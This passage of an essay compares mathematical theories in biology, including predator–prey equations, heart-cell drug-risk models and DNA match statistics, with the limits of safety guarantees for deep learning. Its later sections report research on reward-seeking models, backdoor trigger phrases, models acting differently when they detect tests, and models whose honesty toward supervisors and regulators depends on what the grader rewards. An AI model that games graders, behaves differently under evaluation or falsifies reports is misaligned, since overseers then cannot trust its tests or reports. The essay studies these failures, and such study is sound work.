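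These averages imply that removing predators and prey at the same rate can increase the average number of prey. If a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.02 and d = 0.5, there are on average 25 prey and 10 predators. Fishing that removes both species at a rate of 0.2 lowers a to 0.8 and raises d to 0.7. The average number of predators then falls to 8, but the average number of prey rises to 35. Volterra used this result to explain why predatory fish had made up a larger share of Adriatic catches during the First World War, when there was less fishing. For the same reason, a pesticide that kills both a pest and its predators may leave farmers with more of the pest.

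The equations are much worse at forecasting actual numbers. The Russian biologist Georgii Gause tested them in the early 1930s with *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, and its predator *Didinium*. In a plain test tube the predators ate all the prey and then starved. When Gause added sediment in which the prey could hide, the predators died out and the prey multiplied. He got repeated cycles only by adding a new individual of each species every few days.

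One possible reason lies in the equations themselves. They treat animals as a continuous quantity, so a population can shrink to a tiny fraction of an individual and still recover. If the prey peak at ten times their average number, they later fall to about 1/2,200 of that average. For an average of 25 animals, the low point is about a hundredth of an animal, which in a test tube means extinction. The size of the cycles also depends entirely on the starting numbers, and any disturbance changes it permanently. Ecologists can correct these faults by adding terms for hiding places, crowding or a predator's limited appetite, but the corrected equations often behave quite differently from the original ones.

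### The seven cases together

The answers below are judgements, and another reader could reasonably disagree with several of them. The last column gives the outcome and roughly how long it took before experiments could test each theory fairly.

| Theory | Can data correct the simplifications? | Parameters measured independently? | Tested a prediction that could fail? | Domain of validity stated? | Outcome |
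|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashevsky's cell division | No | No | Only on changes of shape | No | Stalled, about 20 years |
| Population genetics | Mostly | Partly, decades later | Yes | Mostly | Succeeded, about 30 years |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Yes | Nearly all | Yes | Yes | Succeeded, about 4 years |
| Luria–Delbrück | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Succeeded, a few months |
| Comma-free code | No | None to measure | Yes | No | Refuted, about 5 years |
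| Turing patterns | In principle | Not for decades | Not for decades | No | Revived, 38 years in a gel and over 50 in tissue |
| Lotka–Volterra | Yes | Seldom | Yes, and it failed | No | Useful insight and poor forecasts, about 8 years |

The questions work fairly well for Luria and Delbrück, but they would have led a funder to misjudge Turing's theory badly. A funder who applied them in 1985 would have found no measured rates and no successful test in living tissue, and would probably have stopped funding the work. That decision would have been fair on the evidence, but it would have underestimated the theory's prospects. The obstacle was mostly technology, since biologists could not yet find the molecules. As with population genetics, though, experimenters could learn from the theory what to look for, in this case two interacting substances, one of which spreads farther than the other.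 It therefore deserved more patience than a funder relying on the questions would have shown.

The comma-free code is a different kind of error. It had no adjustable parameters and made a definite prediction, so it does well on the second and third questions, but it was false. We can use these questions to find theories that experiments can test, but not to determine which of those theories are true. Knowing that a theory is testable is still useful, because a wrong theory does much less harm if it is abandoned after five years instead of twenty.

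Judging theories by these questions also undervalues those that teach people how to think about a problem. Lotka and Volterra's result about fishing is useful even though nobody should use their equations to forecast next year's catch. The table also omits Rashevsky's influence. Abraham names Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of artificial intelligence, among those who said Rashevsky had played a part in their intellectual development.

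### Hindsight and selection

Seven cases are still very few. If the table contains four successes and three failures, a question unrelated to success that happens to give four yeses and three noes has a 1 in 35 chance of matching the outcomes perfectly. Somebody who tries twenty such questions has a 44% chance of finding at least one that matches. Twenty is only an illustration, but the people who came up with the questions here already knew some of the answers, which creates a similar risk.

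Hindsight affects the scoring too. In 1956, Crick and his colleagues had no evidence for or against the idea that cells read genes from a fixed starting point. Their decision to set it aside looks careless now because biologists have since learned that cells do this. Similarly, it is easy to write "in principle" in Turing's row now that others have found the molecules, but in 1985 that entry might well have been "no".

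The choice of cases is probably the most serious weakness. All seven are famous, including the failures, whereas most abandoned theories leave little trace. Suppose that 10 of 100 theory-first programmes eventually succeed, and that the questions favour 8 of those 10 but also 18 of the 90 that fail. If a funder backed all 26 favoured programmes, less than a third would succeed. We would have reasonable historical evidence about the 8 successes but almost none about the 18 failures. A stronger test would be to answer the questions now for programmes whose outcomes are unknown, including those in deep learning theory, and compare the answers with what happens over the next ten or twenty years.

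## How biological models came to support safety and legal decisions

Drug developers now use descendants of Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 nerve equations to judge whether a medicine might disturb the heart, and criminal courts hear probabilities that rest on the Hardy–Weinberg proportions from population genetics. Neither theory was developed for these purposes. Both were decades old before anyone used them this way, and both still needed a good deal of extra work.

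### Drugs that disturb the heartbeat

A heart muscle cell fires somewhat as a nerve does, but it takes a few hundred milliseconds to return to rest. Much of that return comes from potassium leaving through a channel called hERG. If a drug blocks the channel, the cell recovers more slowly, which can set off premature beats and then torsade de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal rhythm disturbance. On an electrocardiogram (ECG), slower recovery shows up as a longer QT interval. *Computational cardiology and risk stratification for sudden cardiac death* reports that some antihistamines, antibiotics and antipsychotics have been withdrawn from the market because of this risk. The painkiller propoxyphene was also withdrawn in 2010, when it had an estimated 10 million patients in the United States.

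In 2005, international guidelines recommended testing new drugs for hERG block and a longer QT interval. These tests catch most of the dangerous drugs but also flag many harmless ones, because a drug that blocks hERG may also block the calcium and sodium currents that keep the cell excited, and the effects can offset each other. Companies therefore dropped some drugs that might have been safe.

The FDA, the US drug regulator, dates the attempt to do better to 2013, when regulators, companies and academics began the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay, or CiPA. It has three steps:

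1. Technicians measure how strongly the drug blocks four currents in living cells. For the calcium current and two sodium currents, they find the concentration that blocks half the current, IC₅₀, and a number h that describes how steeply the block increases. At concentration C, the drug then blocks a fraction Cʰ/(Cʰ + IC₅₀ʰ) of the current. If h is 1 and IC₅₀ is ten times the highest concentration in a patient's blood, the drug blocks 9% of the current at that concentration and 29% at four times as much. For hERG they measure five numbers that describe how the drug binds to the channel over time.

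2. A computer applies these blocks to a model of a human heart cell. Denis Noble had adapted Hodgkin and Huxley's equations to the heart by 1962, and the model in CiPA, named after Thomas O'Hara and Yoram Rudy, still treats many of its currents in their way. Its numbers come largely from experiments on human heart cells.

3. The model calculates the net charge that the main currents carry across the membrane during a heartbeat, averaged over one to four times the highest normal concentration of the drug. The result is the torsade metric score, and a lower score means a higher risk. With measurements made by hand, a score below 0.0579 microcoulombs per microfarad puts a drug in the high-risk class, and a score above 0.0689 puts it in the low-risk class.

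### Freezing the model before the test

*Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder and colleagues, 2018) reports a stricter test than fitting a model to drugs whose risks are already known, which would prove little. Cardiologists and electrophysiologists had sorted 28 drugs into high, intermediate and low risk, using public data and their own judgement. The modellers used 12 of these drugs to adjust the model and set the two thresholds between the risk categories. They then fixed the model, the thresholds and the standards for judging success before applying the model to the other 16 drugs.

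The two tests used different sets of measurements, one made entirely by hand and one in which an automated system measured the sodium and calcium currents. Both sets included the same hERG data, so the tests are only partly independent.

| Result on the 16 validation drugs | By hand | Partly automated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a high- or intermediate-risk drug as more dangerous than a low-risk one | 89% | 98% |
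| Chance of ranking a high-risk drug as more dangerous than one from the other two classes | 100% | 94% |
| Mean classification error (0 if every score falls in the right class) | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Most of the results were good or excellent by the agreed standards, although Li and colleagues admit that the standards were arbitrary. The sample of 16 drugs was also very small, so a test that misclassifies 17% of all drugs would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 16 right.

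Measurements of the same channel vary from cell to cell, so Li and colleagues calculated 2,000 scores for each drug, each from a different plausible set of measurements. The spread of the scores shows how much confidence a classification deserves. When technicians took the measurements by hand, 75% of the scores for risperidone, an antipsychotic of intermediate risk, fell in the low-risk zone. A single score would probably have fallen there too, with no indication that 25% of the scores were outside it.

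The model ranked and classified three drugs wrongly in one test but not in the other. The most worrying error involved disopyramide, a high-risk drug that appeared safer than it is when the model used automated measurements. The equations were identical in both tests, but the manual and automated measurements gave different values for how strongly disopyramide blocks the late sodium current. Of the 28 drugs, 25 appeared to block that current less strongly in the manual measurements. The model also leaves out some relevant pharmacology. Risperidone, for example, breaks down in the body into another active substance that may affect the heart more than risperidone does.

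Li and colleagues also checked whether the cell model was necessary. Simpler formulas that used only the measured blocking strengths, without simulating a cell, did worse. But the cell model also did worse when it received only the simple measure of hERG block, so part of the improvement came from measuring hERG block more thoroughly.

### What regulators now accept

In early 2026, *Toward Standardized Methodologies for Drug-Induced Proarrhythmia Classification* (Costi, Ferrero and Rodriguez Matas, 2026) still described CiPA as a proposed framework under evaluation. The international body that writes the E14 and S7B guidelines approved a revision in August, and the FDA published the American version in October as *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026). A computer model may now replace the hERG test or the QT study in animals as a core part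 of the risk assessment, if it has qualified for that use.

The conditions apply to any model, including CiPA's. Developers must define what their model predicts, disclose the whole algorithm, and state which drugs and laboratory methods it covers. They must fix their analysis plan in advance and use different drugs for training and validation. They must also explain how the model's inputs relate to the mechanism of the arrhythmia, and carry measurement uncertainty through to the predicted risk.

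Even after a model is qualified, each laboratory that adopts it has to calibrate and validate it again with some of the original reference drugs before its results are acceptable. Disopyramide shows why this is sensible. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advances and prospects in comprehensive in vitro proarrhythmia assay*, still count differences between laboratories among the main obstacles to wider use.

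Even a qualified model supplies only part of the evidence. Developers also record ECGs in people, usually at doses above the normal one. To avoid more intensive heart monitoring in later trials, they generally have to show that the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the change in the heart-rate-corrected QT interval is below 10 milliseconds. This has to hold at the highest exposure patients are likely to reach, for instance when another drug or failing kidneys cause the body to remove the medicine more slowly.

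### DNA matches and the product rule

Suppose a bloodstain at a crime scene has the same DNA profile as a suspect. The court needs to know how often an unrelated person would match by chance. A profile records a person's two alleles at each of several markers, which are places where DNA varies widely between people. Most possible profiles appear in no database, so analysts cannot estimate a profile's frequency by counting. Instead, they calculate the frequency at each marker from the Hardy–Weinberg proportions, which are p² for two copies of the same allele and 2pq for two different ones, where p and q are the allele frequencies. They then use the product rule, multiplying these frequencies across the markers.

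The National Academies' *Population Genetics*, a chapter of a 1996 report on DNA evidence, gives an example with two markers. The alleles have frequencies of 0.046 and 0.083 at the first and 0.224 and 0.032 at the second, so the profile's frequency is

(2 × 0.046 × 0.083) × (2 × 0.224 × 0.032) = 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,100. With four or five markers, the figure usually falls to one in many millions.

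The rule assumes that people choose partners without regard to these markers or to ancestry, and that the markers are independent of one another. In *Population genetics in forensic DNA typing*, Lewontin and Hartl (1991) objected that the broad racial categories in the databases contain ethnic groups that differ genetically, because people tend to marry within their own group. They warned that multiplying average frequencies could therefore produce serious errors, and argued that only extensive sampling of many ethnic groups could make the method scientifically valid.

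A small example shows the problem. Imagine a population made up of two groups of equal size, in which an allele has frequencies of 0.05 and 0.15. The average is 0.1, so the product rule expects 1% of people to have two copies. The true share is the average of 0.05² and 0.15², or 1.25%. The average of the squares always exceeds the square of the average by the variance of the allele's frequency between groups. Geneticists write this variance as p(1 − p)θ, where θ is 0 if the groups are identical and increases as they diverge. The corrected frequency of people with two copies is therefore

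p² + p(1 − p)θ

In this example θ is about 0.028.

The National Academies adopted this correction for markers at which a laboratory can reliably identify both alleles. They recommended a θ of 0.01 for the United States in general and 0.03 for some small, isolated populations. If p is 0.1 and θ is 0.03, the correction raises the expected frequency of people with two copies of the allele from 0.01 to 0.0127. For a person with two copies of such an allele at all 13 markers of a profile, it raises the match probability by a factor of 1.27¹³, or about 22.

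That is an extreme case. At the markers now in common use, people have two different alleles about three-quarters of the time, so a typical profile has a repeated allele at only about three of 13 markers. For such a profile, the correction roughly doubles the match probability. The National Academies did not correct the formula 2pq, used for people with two different alleles, because mixing groups usually makes its estimate slightly too high. An estimate that is too high understates the evidence against the suspect, which is the safer error.

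### How the dispute ended

Early data had seemed to support the critics. Databases contained far more people with two copies of the same allele than expected under Hardy–Weinberg proportions, and one geneticist described "spectacular deviations." The cause turned out to be the laboratory method, which sometimes missed one of a person's two different alleles, so the person appeared to have two copies of the other.

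Larger databases later let researchers check the product rule directly. They used match rates at single markers to predict how many pairs of people would match at two or three markers, then counted the pairs that did.

| Group and number of markers | Matching pairs predicted | Matching pairs counted |
|---|---|---|
| White, two markers | 33,013 | 33,131 |
| White, three markers | 321 | 291 |
| Black, two markers | 5,137 | 5,246 |
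| Black, three markers | 35 | 39 |
| American Indian, two markers | 1,964 | 2,320 |
| American Indian, three markers | 32 | 66 |

The rule works well for the first two groups. It works much less well for American Indians, as Lewontin and Hartl's argument would suggest, because that category combines many distinct tribes. Their objection was correct in principle, but the error was small for most people in the databases. Showing that the error was small required roughly the kind of data they had asked for.

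A 1992 National Academies report had recommended discarding any marker that departed significantly from the Hardy–Weinberg proportions. The 1996 report rejected this test because a large database can reveal a trivial departure, while a small one can miss a serious departure. Under the 1992 rule, laboratories would often have discarded the markers they had studied best. It was better to assume that every marker departs a little, estimate how much, and correct for it.

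A harder case arises when the suspect and the real culprit may come from the same isolated community. Once one member is known to have a profile, another is more likely to have it too. David Balding and Richard Nichols published a formula for this in 1994. For two different alleles it gives

2[θ + (1 − θ)p][θ + (1 − θ)q] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)]

If p and q are both 0.1 and θ is 0.03, the match probability at one marker is 0.0295 instead of 0.02, and the combined probability over 13 such markers is about 160 times higher. Balding and Nichols wanted analysts to assume a shared subgroup routinely. The National Academies considered that too cautious and reserved the formula for cases where there was good reason to suspect a shared subgroup.

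British practice is more cautious. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Allele frequency databases and reporting guidance for the DNA (short tandem repeat)*, updated in 2024, recommends a θ of 0.03 for routine use and up to 0.05 for small, isolated populations. In over 99.9% of simulated cases, using the suspect's own population group with a θ of 0.03 gave weaker evidence than using any of three other groups with no correction. Experts also never report that a match is more than about a billion times more likely if the suspect left the DNA than if an unrelated person did. The lowest figure calculated for the 15-marker profiles in the underlying study was about a trillion.

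These margins don't cover close relatives. If a person has two different alleles at each of 13 markers, and each allele has a frequency of 0.1, the chance that an unrelated person matches is about 1 in 10²². For a full sibling, it is about 1 in 5 million. The National Academies therefore recommends testing any relatives who might have committed the crime.

A match probability also means less than many people assume. If one person in a million has a certain profile, about ten people in a city of 10 million have it, so the profile alone does not make the odds of the suspect's guilt a million to one. The figure does not include the chance that a laboratory mixed up two samples.

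### From a theory to a claim that people rely on

The drug assay and the DNA calculation came from different sciences, but people took similar steps to make them fit for use.

| Step | Heart-cell model | DNA match |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a narrow question | Which of three risk classes does a drug belong to, for one type of arrhythmia? | How often would an unrelated person have this profile? |
| Fix the inputs | Measured block of four currents, frozen thresholds | Allele frequencies from a reference database, a recommended θ |
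| Hold data back for validation | 16 drugs | Counts of multi-marker matches that the calculation did not use |
| State the domain of validity | Drugs that act by mechanisms in the model, in laboratories that have calibrated it | Unrelated people from groups with adequate data |
| Allow a margin for error | A range of 2,000 scores per drug | A cautious θ, and in Britain a cap of a billion |
| Use other evidence | Laboratory and animal tests, ECGs in people | The rest of the case, and relatives' profiles |

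The DNA validation is the weaker of the two because the predicted and observed matches came from the same databases. A new sample of people would have been a stricter test.

Population genetics showed which way the error would usually go when analysts ignored subgroups, so they knew where to add a margin. The heart-cell equations showed how the effects of blocking several currents combine. But neither theory could determine how much error a court or regulator should accept, or prevent a laboratory from measuring badly. That required committees, reference drugs and databases, which took years to assemble.

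Both claims are statistical. The heart-cell model misclassifies some drugs, and even a very rare profile could belong to someone else. Neither method gives a worst-case bound, which is one reason regulators and courts want other evidence as well.

A company could look for the laboratory method that makes its drug seem safest, and a lawyer could look for a database with frequencies that help their case. Fixed analysis plans limit the first problem, and the National Academies addressed the second by insisting that substitute databases come from closely related groups. But testing does not change how a drug blocks channels or alter a person's DNA, so results on past cases are a reasonable guide to similar future ones. This inference would be much less secure for an AI system that could recognise a test and behave differently during it.

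Before relying on a theory, a regulator or safety researcher should ask which decision it is meant to support and how often it has been wrong on cases its developers did not use to build it. A programme is failing at this step if its members respond by citing the theory's successes on other questions.

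## What a safety guarantee would need from deep learning theory

Deep learning theorists can predict some averages well, such as how the loss falls with more data, but a safety guarantee has to limit how often a specified harm occurs, including on inputs nobody has tried. Researchers have so far proved such limits only for very small networks, and the methods that work on large language models measure behaviour without proving anything about it.

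### From averages to rare failures

Suppose a company tests a model on 10,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. This drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. Over ten million uses, that limit allows up to about 3,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in ten million, the company would need about 30 million tests without a failure and a reliable way to judge every answer.

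The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. If a model fails only on one kind of request, and that kind makes up one in 100,000 of the requests the company draws its tests from, the company has about a 90% chance of never seeing a failure. If users later gain access to new tools and this kind grows to one request in 100, ten million uses will produce 100,000 failures. A hostile user can cause a higher failure rate by searching for the bad requests and sending only those, so the limit of 3 in 10,000 no longer holds once someone chooses the inputs.

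Even a perfect theory of the loss would help little with a safety guarantee. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000, and its loss on that request is higher by 1, its average loss rises by 0.00001. The losses of the two versions of GPT-3 in the hyperparameter-transfer experiment differed by 0.05, which is 5,000 times as much. Sharpness is no better a guide, because it measures the curvature of the loss and not what the network does with a particular request. To support a guarantee, a theory would have to connect something researchers can calculate with the harmful behaviour itself.

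### Proofs about small networks

A computer can test a small enough network on every possible input. A network that takes four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63, has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. A language model that takes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, so any proof about it has to cover enormous numbers of inputs at once.

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to do this by using mechanistic interpretability to shorten proofs. They trained small transformers from 151 random starting points to pick the largest number from a short list, and wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that put a lower bound on the networks' accuracy. For example, if an analyst knows that a network works by paying most attention to the largest number, the proof can check how strongly the network favours each number over each other number. This takes 4,096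 comparisons (64 × 64) instead of 17 million, though the proof must also allow for anything the explanation leaves out.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was allowing for unexplained errors. If 1,000 unexplained terms can each change a score by up to 0.01, they typically add up to no more than about 0.3 when their signs are random. But a proof has to cover the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 10. In a network with many layers, such errors compound.

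These proofs are rigorous, but they concern average accuracy. A network proven to be right on at least 95% of lists could still be wrong on up to 5% of them, and an adversary would choose from those.

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious programme called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. The verifier can check a proposed action instead of the network that proposed it, so the size of the network matters less.

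Engineers have verified networks for narrow tasks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units and took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Such a proof holds for every permitted combination of inputs, so it bounds the network's worst-case output. It does not show that the sensors measure distance correctly or that the pilot follows the advice.

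That limitation becomes much more serious when the world model has to describe more than two aircraft. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof is about symbols and protects people only as far as the symbols match the world. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, a verifier would need a trustworthy model of human biology, which nobody has. Supporters of the programme reply that a world model can cautiously allow for several possibilities where scientists are unsure. This seems reasonable for a power grid, whose parts engineers designed and can measure, but much less convincing for a conversation, where the harm depends on what a person believes and does next. If the world model omits how the harm happens, a better verifier won't help, just as better constants would not have helped Rashevsky's droplet model.

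### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, study heuristic arguments as a weaker alternative to proof. A heuristic argument starts by assuming that quantities are independent, then revises the estimate when somebody finds a connection between them. Suppose two safety filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests. The initial estimate is that both will miss 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. If an analyst notices that both filters rely on the same list of words, the estimate might rise to 1 in 100. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can therefore be badly wrong because of a connection nobody noticed.

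In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways of estimating how often transformers with one, two and four layers produce rare outputs. They chose tokens that the models output between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running about four billion samples. One type of method searches for inputs that make the output likely, then corrects the estimate for that search. Another fits a distribution to the network's internal scores and extends it to values too extreme to appear in the sample. Both types did better than simple sampling, and the search methods did best.

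Each has a weakness as a basis for safety claims. Searching fails if the trigger is hard to find, as a secret password would be. Estimates made by extending a distribution are very sensitive to its shape. If an output occurs only when a score is five standard deviations above its average, a normal distribution gives a rate of about 1 in 3.5 million. If the true spread is 10% larger than the estimate, the rate is nearly ten times as high. Wu and Hilton also chose outputs that a computer could easily recognise, whereas even people can disagree about whether an answer is deceptive.

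### How much an explanation may leave out

Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst case for everything their explanations omitted. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope that renormalisation, a method from physics for averaging over fine details, can justify a smaller allowance for what an explanation omits.

Existing tools offer no principled way to choose the level of detail. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a network's internal activity into features, of which only a few are active at a time. If a researcher makes the autoencoder larger, a feature for "scientist" may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues want to find the levels of detail that the network learned and match the tool to them. They also want to know when finer details can have only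 a limited effect on the coarser description, a condition they call separation of scales. They aim to guarantee that this condition holds, or at least to develop a diagnostic that detects when it fails.

Greenspan and colleagues' clearest example is diffusion models, which generate images. Engineers add noise to pictures and train a network to remove it. Heavy noise leaves only the overall composition visible, while light noise leaves the textures too, so the noise level orders features from coarse to fine. Language models have no such built-in order. Researchers could rank features by the length of text they depend on or by the strength of correlations inside the network, but the two rankings may differ. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen scale could produce cryptic descriptions and undermine the guarantees. They don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the physicist's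 strict sense.

So far this is a research agenda, and it has not produced a bound for any network. Physicists can usually drop details that hardly affect large-scale measurements, but in a network, a detail that hardly matters on average may still be dangerous. Suppose someone secretly trained a model to write malicious code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The few weights responsible would matter only for the rare requests that contain it. A good early test would be to train a model this way and check whether the method keeps those weights in its description or averages them away.

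### Steering a network through its data

Supporters of singular learning theory want to prevent the problem earlier, by choosing training data that lead a network to develop a safe internal structure. Their main measure is the learning coefficient λ, which is lower for simpler solutions.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tracks λ as an agent learns to find cheese in a maze. In about a third of the episodes, the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it was equally likely to be anywhere. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head firmly for the top-left region, collecting the cheese if it could on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each stage, its regret, or shortfall from the best possible score, dropped and the estimate of λ rose.

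An agent in the second stage would do well on any test that put the cheese in the corner, although it has learned to seek the corner, not the cheese. An estimate of λ might distinguish it from an agent in the third stage. The example also shows how data could influence what an agent learns. If the cheese were in the corner in 99% of episodes, the corner-seeking agent would fail at most 1% of the time, leaving few failures for training to correct.

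But λ is a single number, and it could rise because the agent has learned the intended goal or because it has learned a more complicated way to cheat. To steer a language model, researchers would need to work backwards from the structure they want to the data that would produce it. The work on a maze agent is far from achieving that, and Vaintrob's doubts about whether the theory's central formula applies to real networks are still relevant.

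### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program, another model or a person scores the results. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, but it can also strengthen traits that nobody meant to reward.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing how common a trait is and how strongly different training pressures make it more or less common. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread with quantities that people can measure and compare. They tested the framework on several training pipelines and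 models.

Its most important prediction for safety is that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and doing it. Suppose a company trains a model for 1,000 steps. If it divides them evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 steps of reinforcement. With 100 environments, the trick gets only 10. Reward-seeking can benefit from all 1,000 steps in both cases, if what the model learns about it in one environment carries over to the others. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simpler toy model, reaches a similar conclusion, that sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if the model is very unlikely to do it at the start.

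Two other works from late 2026 connect training with the mathematics of evolution more directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe how a trait's average changes under selection. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The change in the trait's average level T is

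ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The first term is the covariance, which is positive if training favours answers that have more of the trait. The second covers changes in an answer's own score. It is zero for a trait such as flattery, because an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and that one training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of all other answers by 0.95. The covariance is 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises to 24%, even if the grader does not check for flattery.

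Soubki and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. For a model that is weak at arithmetic, following hints that are right at least half the time is more accurate than guessing among four options, so training strengthened the habit without rewarding it directly.

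The equation's close match to the rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because the equation is true by definition for traits of this kind and ω compares the model's probabilities before and after each step. Researchers can therefore use the equation to account for a change that has already happened, but they cannot forecast one with it alone. Haldane's estimate for the peppered moth had the same limitation until others measured survival in the field.

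The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to a forecast. Its equation uses a behaviour's frequency π before reinforcement learning and its advantage g, which measures how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The log-odds L, or ln[π/(1 − π)], change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

The constant κη describes the training recipe. The developers fitted it to a single run and then used it to predict gains in reward across behaviours related to different principles. These predictions were more accurate than ones based on the initial frequencies alone.

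When a behaviour is rare, its log-odds change roughly in proportion to its frequency. The same is true of a rare recessive allele in Haldane's equation, but for a different reason. Selection has little effect on the allele because a dominant allele masks most copies, whereas a rare behaviour appears in few of the answers that the model learns from. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts in 0.1% of answers takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 1%. Halfway through that time, the rarer behaviour is still in about 0.2% of answers, so a safety test at that point could easily miss a behaviour that later becomes common.

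The comparison with genetics doesn't extend much further. Genes pass from parent to offspring by known rules, but a training step that strengthens one behaviour also alters others through the weights they share. Mayr criticised "beanbag genetics" for treating genes as if they acted independently, and the same criticism applies to any equation that treats behaviours one at a time.

### Measuring reward-seeking

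A reward-seeking model and one that shares its developers' aims can behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

Researchers trained one copy of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. These described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, and an authority that prefers ordinary for-loops. The authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences, then had both copies write code. The grader gap is the rate at which the first copy used comprehensions minus the rate at which the second did. If the rates are 70% and 30%,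 the gap is 40 percentage points in the graders' favour. The gap is negative when the model tends to follow the authority's preference instead. Both copies were trained on documents describing both styles, so exposure to comprehensions alone cannot explain a gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed small. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader, not to authority in general.

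They also tested honesty. In one scenario, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The model's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task affected its honesty far more in the late version than in the early one. The pattern was the same in a second scenario, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

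They tested the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward, and its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap increased less in a second cheating model, consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned the cheating less fully. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

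Few other measurements of a model's motives are checked this carefully. But the ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored 33, so a positive gap alone doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and nobody knows what gap would. The main result also comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

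The o3 experiment also does not test van der Weij and colleagues' prediction about variety, because the later versions just had more training. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of computing power, some in a few environments and others in many, and compare their grader gaps.

Reward-seeking undermines the sampling calculation behind a guarantee, even without a hostile user. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of grading, it may pass 10,000 tests because it recognised them as tests, and the results would not show how it behaves when it isn't being graded.

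### What safety claims rest on today

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments that its own models are safe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, an independent evaluator. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR assessed an unredacted version of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged that this report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

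Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, although it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating.

If the same evidence can support either rating, choosing between them is partly a matter of opinion. Readers of a redacted public version also cannot check everything that METR could. By the definition used here, such a rating is an expert judgement and not yet a safety guarantee.

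Developers could strengthen their safety claims without new theory, for example by publishing more of the evidence or by planting known faults to test whether their monitoring catches them.

### What partial theory can do

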